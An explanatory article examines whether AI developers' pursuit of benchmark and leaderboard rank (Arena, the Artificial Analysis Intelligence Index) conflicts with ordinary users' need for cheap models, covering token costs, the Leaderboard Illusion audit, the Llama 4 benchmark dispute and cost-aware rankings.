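# AI benchmark rankings and the demand for cheap, ordinary AI: do developers' incentives match users' needs?

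## What is the alleged conflict between benchmark rankings and ordinary users?

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and much of what people ask them to do is routine, such as drafting, summarising, translating, looking things up and answering customers. An office might use one to sort a thousand incoming emails into complaints, invoices, orders and everything else, which a new temp could learn to do in five minutes. The companies that develop these models tend to advertise them by their results on much harder work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the most capable model it sells to the general public, reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, alongside results in coding, protein design and robotics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement, opens with a score of 98% on the hardest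 tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. These figures don't show an office manager how accurately either model would sort the emails or how much it would cost.

Critics argue that developers have an incentive to put rankings ahead of ordinary users. They say developers compete for the top places in public rankings, which reward large and expensive models, while ordinary users would do better with something cheaper or simpler.

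### What the rankings measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. The model gets one attempt at each, a second model checks its answer against the correct one, and the score is the percentage right. Because every model answers the same questions, the scores can be compared directly, but only for those questions and test conditions. One such condition is the effort setting, which controls how much computing a model uses on each answer. Most of the scores that Anthropic gives for Fable 5.2 come from the highest setting, which is also the most expensive.

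Arena, a website that earlier went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and picks the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns these votes into a leaderboard, or public ranking, with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model receives a number for its strength, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths, *a* and *b*:

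P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two models of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a vote, and a lead of one unit gives the stronger model a 73% chance. Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. It also corrects for style, since a voter may favour an answer for its length or neat formatting. The resulting rank measures which answers visitors preferred to their own questions, some of which are presumably about emails. But visitors cannot take the models' prices into account when they do not know which models wrote the answers.

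A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1, described in the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains ten points on it gains one point on the index. AA-Briefcase, one of the heaviest components at 15%, tests a model on business projects that span several simulated weeks and involve thousands of files. AutomationBench-AA, probably the component closest to handling an office inbox, counts for 5% and consists of 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Zendesk. Artificial Analysis also reports the cost of running the index on a model but does not include it in the score. The firm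 cautions that the index "may not apply directly to every use case" but maintains that no other single measure is more useful for comparing models.

### What a thousand emails cost

Developers sell models in tiers that differ in size and price. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a range from Astra, for the most demanding work, through Sol and Terra to Luna, for "focused, high-volume tasks". Anthropic's tiers are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

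A company that wants to build a model into its own software usually reaches it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and pays by the token. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe what sellers meter: the text that the customer sends (input), the text that the model writes in reply (output) and reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working toward an answer. Reasoning tokens normally appear on the bill as output, even though the customer may never read them. Sellers also give a discount on cached input, meaning text such as standing instructions that the customer sends again and again. Leaving caching aside, the bill comes to:

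cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose each email and its sorting instructions together take up 500 tokens, and the model replies with a 20-token label. A thousand emails then use 500,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The table applies the list prices per million tokens that Anthropic's *Pricing* gave in December 2026 for the company's flagship model and its lightest one. The last row assumes the model also produces 300 reasoning tokens for each email.

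| | Claude Fable 5.2 (flagship) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (light) |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens, input / output | $8 / $40 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 500,000 input tokens | $4.00 | $0.05 |
| 20,000 output tokens | $0.80 | $0.01 |
| Total | $4.80 | $0.06 |
| Total with reasoning tokens | $16.80 | $0.21 |

The flagship costs eighty times as much in both cases, because its input and output prices are each eighty times higher. The ratio is the same for OpenAI's models. *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and OpenAI has set the standard price of GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50.

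In practice the gap can be much wider, because the two models may not use the same number of tokens. OpenAI notes in its rate card for business customers that a higher effort setting doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and so the total cost. Customers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Luna, but the lowest setting on GPT-6 Astra is "low". If Fable used 1,000 reasoning tokens on each email and Haiku used none, the bills would be $44.80 and $0.06, a ratio of nearly 750.

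Discounts pull the other way, or leave the ratio where it was. Anthropic halves both models' prices for customers who can wait for their results, which an office sorting yesterday's mail probably can. It discounts cached input more steeply on Fable than on Haiku, so for that part of the bill the flagship costs only twenty times as much. Comparisons across generations of models need some care too. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones, so an unchanged list price can hide a higher bill. (Both models in the table are new enough to count tokens the newer way.)

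For a single office, the $4.80 bill is trivial. A company that sorts a million emails a day would pay $4,800 a day for the flagship and $60 for the light model, which is a large enough difference to matter. Which model is the better buy also depends on how many mistakes each one makes. If a misfiled email wastes two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, each mistake costs a dollar. In the simplest version of the example, the flagship then pays for itself if it makes at least five fewer mistakes per thousand emails than the light model. That threshold is the same at any volume, but only the large company has much reason to measure whether the flagship meets it.

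The office in this example does not have to buy the flagship, because developers also sell and recommend cheaper models. Anthropic lists Haiku 5.5 for "classification, extraction, and routing", which fairly describes sorting email, and on Fable's product page it recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding and knowledge work. If the critics are right that there is a conflict, it has to lie in where developers put their research effort, which models they promote and set as defaults, and how easily a customer can find out that a cheap one would do.

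### Whose interests are at stake

"Ordinary users" covers several groups, and they do not all want the same thing.

People on free plans don't benefit directly from a lower price per token. They care about speed, ease of use, the quality of the answer and how soon they reach a usage limit. The developer pays for every answer they receive, so it has its own reason to give them a light model, regardless of the rankings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, free users can use Haiku 5.5, while Fable 5.2 requires a paid plan.

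Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so until they reach their usage limit, a question to the flagship model costs them no more than one to a lighter model. They can therefore sensibly send everything to the strongest model available. They bear the expense later and less visibly. Fast Company's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* reported that AI companies had begun to raise prices and throttle usage as customers on basic subscriptions consumed more tokens.

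A business that pays by the token faces the full eightyfold price difference, but the person who chooses the model may not see the bill. OpenAI's token-based agreements cover employees' ordinary chat as well as automated work, so an employee who picks the flagship model to reword a memo does so at the company's expense.

Developers of AI products build services on models rented from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and every token they use reduces their profit. They can also switch models quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its light model GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported, and the programmer Simon Willison moved a demonstration site from one of Google's light models to Luna. The people who use such a service may not know which model is answering them or have any say in the choice.

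### Three claims inside the charge

Quartz's *The AI benchmark race has a winner. It just isn't you* probably makes the charge most bluntly. In it, Ruchir Puri of IBM argues for giving simple jobs to small models, and Karen Panetta, an engineering professor at Tufts University, says that "the humans don't care about benchmarks". The newsletter writer Azeem Azhar made a similar point to Fast Company: "You don't need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, disagrees, saying that almost every user would pay $20 a month for a near guarantee of a correct answer on the first try. OpenAI contends that its flagship lowers the cost of a task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. Both companies have a commercial interest in their arguments, since IBM builds systems around smaller models and OpenAI sells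 flagships.

What they are arguing about is really three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

**Developers pursue rank.** This claim about motives holds if the wish for a higher place changes what developers train or release, rather than high scores being just a by-product of building what customers ask for. LMArena told its voters that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which models developers release. That statement is relevant, but the company has an interest in its leaderboard seeming important.

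**Rank favours costly models.** This claim depends on whether a larger model, or the same model at a higher effort setting, reliably ranks higher, and on whether a cheap model gets any credit for its low price. If better training methods were the easiest way to improve a model's rank, developers could pursue rank without raising anyone's bills. Developers also seem to differ in how strongly rankings influence them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, contrasted Anthropic, which was building larger and slower models, with other laboratories opting for speed and lower costs.

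**Most users would be better served by something cheaper or easier to use.** This claim combines two separate complaints, one about price and one about ease of use. A light model costs less but doesn't help a customer who doesn't know which of four tiers and as many as six effort settings to pick. Demirer and colleagues give the complaint about price some support. They studied API purchases through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and concluded that for many uses the gains from frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, did not appear to justify the higher prices. They also found that programmers relied on models close to the frontier.

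Much therefore depends on whether "most" refers to people, tokens or dollars. Counting people gives great weight to those who want a letter drafted or a recipe translated, while counting tokens or dollars gives more to companies that run models on long and difficult work. A developer that follows only its revenue will count dollars, so it could neglect the majority of its users even if it didn't care about rankings.

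## Why do AI developers compete for benchmark rank?

People can't easily judge a language model without using it, and even then it takes time. The office with a thousand emails would have to label a sample by hand, run several models on it and count their mistakes, then repeat the test when new models came out a few weeks later. A public score is an easy substitute, and it tends to appear within days of a release, when hardly anyone outside the developer has had time to try the model properly. If enough people rely on the score, a higher one is worth money to the developer, even if the model is no better at sorting email.

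### From rank to reward

A high rank could bring a developer press coverage, investors, customers or recruits, but the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The press pays attention to benchmark rankings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column from a Chinese technology site, reports which models have entered, climbed or fallen in Arena's standings. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model had quickly topped LMArena and that Wall Street analysts saw a new leader in the AI race.

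Gamblers and economists also use rank as shorthand for quality. Polymarket's betting contract *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the company in first place on Arena, with tied scores decided by alphabetical order. A similar Polymarket contract, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, drew $1.88 million in trading. Developers earn nothing from these bets, but they can hardly miss that "best" has come to mean first on Arena. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how markets respond to new models, also measures performance by Arena score, using the highest-rated version when a release includes several.

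The clearest sign that investors respond to rank came in April 2026, when an anonymous video generator called HappyHorse took first place in Artificial Analysis's blind-vote rankings. Many people in China guessed that it came from Alibaba, and the guess helped push the company's shares up by as much as 8% in a day, according to The Star's *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026). Alibaba had not yet commented, and investors had no brand, price or launch event to react to, so the ranking was most of what they had to go on. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed the model that Friday, and Tech Defused put the rise in its shares that day at 2.12%. However, Blockport's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings* notes that technology shares were generally rising that week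 on news about the United States and Iran.

Other market evidence has the same problem. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 6.7% the day after the Gemini 3 launch, according to Sirota in *Alphabets stock has hit an all-time high*, but Parameter notes that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had also just disclosed a stake of more than $4 billion. A broader study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), compared 29 releases from developers that it counts as frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek) with 36 from others. Over the three trading days around a frontier release, shares that usually move with AI beat those that don't by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around the other releases. Investors apparently care which developers are at the frontier, but the study measures returns on AI-exposed companies in general, so it doesn't show what a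 developer gains by moving from third place to first.

Investors respond to more than rank. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but market prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes part of the reaction to the claim that DeepSeek had trained the model unusually cheaply.

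It is harder to show that a high rank attracts customers. According to figures in eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025), Google's Gemini app had already grown from 450 million to 650 million users before Gemini 3 reached the top of Arena, so that ranking can't explain the growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Google's progress with a company-wide "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In his memo, Fortune (2025) reported, he promised a model that beat Gemini 3 on OpenAI's own internal evaluations. This looks like competition for users at least as much as for places on a public leaderboard. A convincing test would track sales after a change in rank unrelated to quality, for example when a leaderboard's operators correct its method and two models swap places. Researchers may plausibly prefer to join the top-ranked company, but that company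 usually also offers high pay and plenty of computing power, and the effects of the three would be difficult to separate.

Developers' spending on rankings is another kind of evidence. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. The revenue comes from selling AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's voters judge models, so its customers include companies it ranks. Some of that money surely goes towards improving products rather than rank. A report about Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, concerns rank more directly. According to AI CERTs, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked on projects to raise the model's place on a coding leaderboard, allegedly with prompts that mirrored the leaderboard's tasks. Arena's chief executive called such work a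 normal part of model development.

A developer also doesn't have to aim for first place overall. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a mathematical model of how developers choose what to submit, allows for contests among open-weight models or among models below a certain cost. Its example is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which had no chance of beating the company's own flagships but could compete in their own class.

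### What happens to work that nobody scores

Suppose rank does pay. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences of this kind of reward in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model an employer needs a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The starkest version has a worker who will put in a reasonable amount of effort for a flat salary and doesn't mind how to divide it. The employer then adds a bonus:

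pay = salary + bonus × output on the measured task

The worker now earns extra only for time spent on the measured task, so any bonus, however small, draws all of their effort to it. An employer that needs both tasks done may do better to pay no bonus, even when the measurement is perfectly accurate. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test results risks having them neglect everything the test leaves out.

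A gentler version suits AI developers better, since they don't usually abandon a task altogether. Imagine a developer with 100 engineers. It assigns *x* of them to raising the model's score on hard mathematics, which a leaderboard measures, and *y* to making the model follow an office's instructions reliably, which no leaderboard measures. Each extra engineer helps less than the one before, so let the developer's reward grow with the square root of the number on each task:

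reward = a√x + b√y, with x + y = 100

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two kinds of work benefit the developer. The developer does best when x/y = (a/b)². If the rates are equal, it puts 50 engineers on each kind of work. If rank brings in enough publicity and investment to double *a*, it puts 80 on mathematics and 20 on office work. A customer who values both equally then loses only about 5% of the total benefit, but one who only wants emails sorted loses 37%.

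This result depends on the developer having a fixed number of engineers and on the tasks being separate. If success in the rankings attracted enough money to hire 250 engineers, the same 80:20 split would leave 50 on office work, as many as before. Training on mathematics might also make a model better at following instructions, which would help office users. Large customers can raise *b* by measuring what they need and switching when they don't get it. The value of *a* also depends on more than rank, because frontier models bring in revenue from people with hard problems.

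Holmström and Milgrom's argument works even if the score stays perfectly accurate, but under Goodhart's law it may not. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Arena's score may track general quality well while developers just build the best models they can. Once they choose and train models to win Arena's votes, a model can gain points without getting much better.

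### The audit of Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and the others came from universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT and from the Allen Institute for AI. The project began in late 2024, when the Cohere researchers noticed that Arena was showing their open-weight model to visitors less often than proprietary ones. When they asked the organisers about it, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once.

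The audit covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It used about two million head-to-head comparisons (which Arena calls "battles"), the leaderboard's published history, and nearly 200,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. To find the unreleased models, the researchers also collected 5,800 live battles between January and March 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten, the startup Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the one it liked best.

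Some developers also received far more data. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some models more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. It did this to open models more often than to proprietary ones.

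The prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To find out what a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that is unrelated to Arena.

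| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while the exam score fell slightly, by 0.6 points for the copy with the most Arena data. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena's kind of prompt. The exam results are weaker evidence for that than they look, because a few hours of practice on chat prompts is unlikely to teach a model more chemistry or law. A test on drafting letters or summarising reports would have been better evidence of whether ordinary users gained anything.

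### Arena's reply, and what luck is worth

Arena disputed most of this. It said that a policy it published in March 2024 let any developer test as many variants as Arena's system had room for, and that large companies submitted more models because they made more. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected, correctly, that a 112% gain on ArenaHard is not a 112% gain on Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge.

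Some of the disagreements between Arena and the paper are smaller than they appear. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of implying 8.8%, but the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total. The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. Arena promised in the same reply to "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, so its earlier text presumably had not made this very clear.

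The sharpest dispute was over how many points a developer gains by testing many variants and keeping the best. The paper reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes.

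Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, and that each measured score was the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. Each error has a 97.7% chance of being below two standard deviations, so the chance that all 27 are is 0.977²⁷, or a little over one half. The highest score therefore has nearly an even chance of being at least two standard deviations too high, and on average it is too high by almost exactly two standard deviations.

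Converting this into points requires the size of a typical error. The September 7 edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a margin of plus or minus 5 points after 27,189 votes. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so after 3,000 votes the standard deviation would be three times as large, or roughly 8 points. The best of 27 identical variants would score about 16 points too high, which is much closer to Arena's estimate than to the paper's.

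Sixteen points is a small difference in quality, since a model with that lead on Arena's scale wins about 52 votes in 100. But the leading models are so close together that 16 points can move a model up several places. In the November 2026 standings that IT之家 reported, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503 points, and 16 more would have put it third. An advantage that came from luck in testing fades as new votes come in, but by then the press has covered the launch. If Arena counted the first 3,000 votes together with 24,000 new ones, fewer than two of the 16 points would remain.

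Cohere's researchers entered two identical copies of one of their image-reading models on Arena's live site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other companies' models fell between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, and a gap of 17 points is well within chance when each score has a margin of about 20. But a chance difference of that size can still change a model's rank, which gives developers a reason to enter the same model twice.

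Real variants are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same as the error, the best of 27 will score about 23 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the winner will score about 43 points above average, with only 6 of them due to luck. The more the variants differ in quality, the less misleading the winner's score is. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's side, also distinguishes real differences from luck and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

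That is a good answer to the charge of inflated scores, but it doesn't address Goodhart's law. The winning variant is the one Arena's voters like best, and they may favour an answer for its style. Collecting more votes will only measure their preferences more precisely. The Decoder quoted one critic who had found Claude 3.5 among the strongest models for everyday use while it ranked much lower on Arena.

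### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of it placed near the top of Arena. Meta had entered an experimental model tuned for conversation, which, as Willison pointed out, was not the version the public could download. Arena issued what Willison called a "pseudo-apology" for letting this happen.

Many independent testers who ran the released models could not match Meta's published results on the other benchmarks, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the discrepancies to differences between the cloud services running the models, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

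In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times another explanation. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore have been genuine, but customers could not get a single model that achieved all of them. LeCun was leaving to start a company and had fallen out with Meta over its concentration on language models, so he had some reason to be harsh. Still, his account fits the outside testers' findings rather better than Al-Dahle's does.

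Critics called Llama 4 a flop, and LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta then paid $14 billion to $15 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. The Decoder described a wave of departures from Meta's AI division. Anyone could download Llama 4 and check it, so the mismatch was easy to expose. A developer that offers its model only through its own service can control which version people test.

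### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tested and to cap the number a developer could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, to choose battles based on which scores were least certain, and to list every retired model. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models but has not adopted the first two proposals.

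Arena instead warns readers. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on September 18, 2025, the site began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. This policy applies to more developers than Arena's original offer, which would have covered only those that tested more than ten models in parallel.

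Arena also tightened its rules on which model a developer may enter. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in October 2026, requires a developer that wants a score at launch through early access on Arena to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. An earlier policy from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose the standing instructions that a public model received during testing, but the October policy no longer mentions this.

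Developers may still test multiple variants in private, as far as Arena's system allows, and Arena still gives them the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

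## Do rankings push developers toward larger and costlier models?

A developer can raise its model's rank by choosing the luckiest of 27 variants, without increasing what anyone pays. Most other ways of gaining points use more computing power, and a ranking that leaves out cost gives developers a reason to keep adding computing power as long as the score rises.

Customers who pay for their own computing stop sooner. Let S be the score a model reaches when it spends c dollars on each task, and let v be what one more point is worth to the customer. The customer wants the largest value of

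v × S − c

while a developer that cares only about its rank wants the largest S. Imagine that every doubling of spending adds three points and that the customer values a point at ten cents per task. Each doubling is then worth 30 cents. Going from 20 cents to 40 is a good buy, and going from 40 to 80 is a waste of money. The developer has no reason to stop at either.

A developer can spend the money on a model with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which generally means more arithmetic for each token. It can train the model to use more reasoning tokens, or offer a higher effort setting that has the same effect. It can also run the model several times on each question. If one attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a program can check the answers, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, at five times the cost.

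Artificial Analysis generally counts only a model's first answer, which makes it harder to raise a score just by submitting several. But a system that drafts several answers internally and submits the best one would still meet this rule. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on abstract visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing.

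### What the last few points cost

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at each of its five effort settings, with the same model and prices throughout. In the table, the cost of output is the number of output tokens times the list price of $50 per million, and the last column is each increase in that cost divided by the points gained.

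| Effort setting | Intelligence Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Cost of output | Minutes per task | Cost of each added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 | 3.1 | – |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 | 6.6 | $44 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 | 8.0 | $123 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | $1,615 | 9.4 | no gain |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 | 19.2 | $550 |

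Going straight from high to max costs about $720 per point, roughly 16 times as much as a point between low and medium. The published scores are rounded, so the later figures are rough, but rounding can't explain a difference that large. The model also reads a lot of text. Including that input, Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task for OpenAI's model at $1.42 on low and $6.24 on max, or about 34 cents more per task for each of the 14 points.

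A model's rank depends a good deal on the setting at which it is run. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, GPT-6 Astra came second with 57 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and ahead of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. At its default setting, Astra would have ranked below Sol, and at its lowest setting, below Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, which scored 46. A developer can gain several places by selling a more expensive setting for a model it has already built. For a time in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the top three entries were all Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings.

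Running a model at a higher effort setting doesn't always improve its score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 on low effort and 66 on max, but used eleven times as many output tokens on max. The last point of that gain added $1.04 to the cost of each task. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model at 49 points on max and 50 on the next setting down.

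These settings are optional, which weakens the critics' case. OpenAI gets its rank from the max setting, but no customer has to use it. The harm comes when buyers assume that a score from the highest setting applies to the setting they will use. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on max, but customers who left the settings alone got the default, which scored 52.

Larger models raise costs in a way that is harder to avoid for anyone who wants the newest flagship. The Decoder reported that running the index on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as on Claude Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. The gain was about three and a half points, at an added cost of roughly $1,400 per point. Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 and used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The average task cost 20% more, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. Without that cut, it would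 have cost 64% more.

A higher score doesn't have to cost more, though. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra at a list price 20% lower. In the same week, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than its predecessor and cost about 17% less per task. Developers can evidently raise their scores by training models better or by spending more to run them, and both count equally in a ranking that leaves out cost.

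### Rankings that include cost

Much of the push to include cost in AI rankings goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. An agent is a program that works through a task in steps, calling a model at each one. Kapoor and colleagues argued that if a benchmark scores only accuracy, agent designers can pursue tiny gains by making unlimited calls to the model. They ran agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted average accuracy against average total cost. Some simple changes cut the number of calls substantially with little loss of accuracy. Other researchers have applied the idea in practical settings. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), for example, records the cost of each task as well as whether the agent completed it.

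On a plot like this, the models worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier, where no other model is at least as good on both score and cost and better on one. Including cost can change the order considerably. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models scored 53 on their highest settings and shared first place on the version of the index then in use. But Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, so Fable 5.1 at that setting wasn't on the frontier. Including cost can also favor a cheap model with a lower score. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 50 when the leaders were above 60, but Willison noted that it was alone at the cheap end of the frontier, at around three cents per task; models with similar scores cost ten times as much.

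Customers can also mix models, which makes the test harder to pass. Suppose one model scores 60 at a dollar per task and another scores 40 at ten cents. Sending half the tasks to each averages 50 at 55 cents per task, so a third model that scores 50 is worth buying only if it costs less than that. Kapoor and colleagues therefore drew straight lines between the best models and counted a model as efficient only if it lay on or above them.

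*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies the method across several benchmarks, and its results cast some doubt on the claim that expensive models win. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Because the most accurate run is always on the frontier, some cheaper run must have been at least as accurate in the other eight. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in tokens, but in only one when they measured it in dollars, because its tokens were expensive. Part of the cost also comes from the scaffold, the software that wraps the model and decides when to call it, so the model developer isn't always responsible for all of it.

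Leaderboards still report costs unevenly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 242 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at a total cost of about $46,000, but found that the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of work on a computer's command line, lacked comparable detail on the cost of each run. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the cost, time and tokens per task for every model. It now calculates cost per task as a weighted average and plots it against the index score. ARC Prize has at times also capped spending. In 2024 it set a $10,000 limit on computing costs for its public leaderboard, which the version of o3 that sampled 1,024 answers far exceeded.

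The frontier plot gives the top scorer no reason to economise, because the top scorer is always on the frontier. A company that finishes second at a high cost looks bad on the plot, but the winner keeps its place there and at the top of the ranking however much it pays for one more point. To make the winner economise, a leaderboard would have to cap spending or put a price on each point, and customers would disagree about the price.

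Developers advertise their models' costs now that somebody publishes them. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, it added that the model cost about a third less than Fable 5 and used fewer than half the output tokens. By November, most of the models on the Intelligence Index's cost frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were from Anthropic and Meta.

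The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the same idea to the whole market. Its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* defines the "AI Economic Frontier" as the highest model performance available at a given price. The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. This suggests competition on value for money, but the OECD uses the price per token, which overstates the value of models that are cheap per token but use many tokens. The brief warns that agents use far more tokens per task, so the effective cost of using AI may rise while prices fall. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* put the number of turns in an agent's task at 20 to 100.

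### Other reasons to build large models

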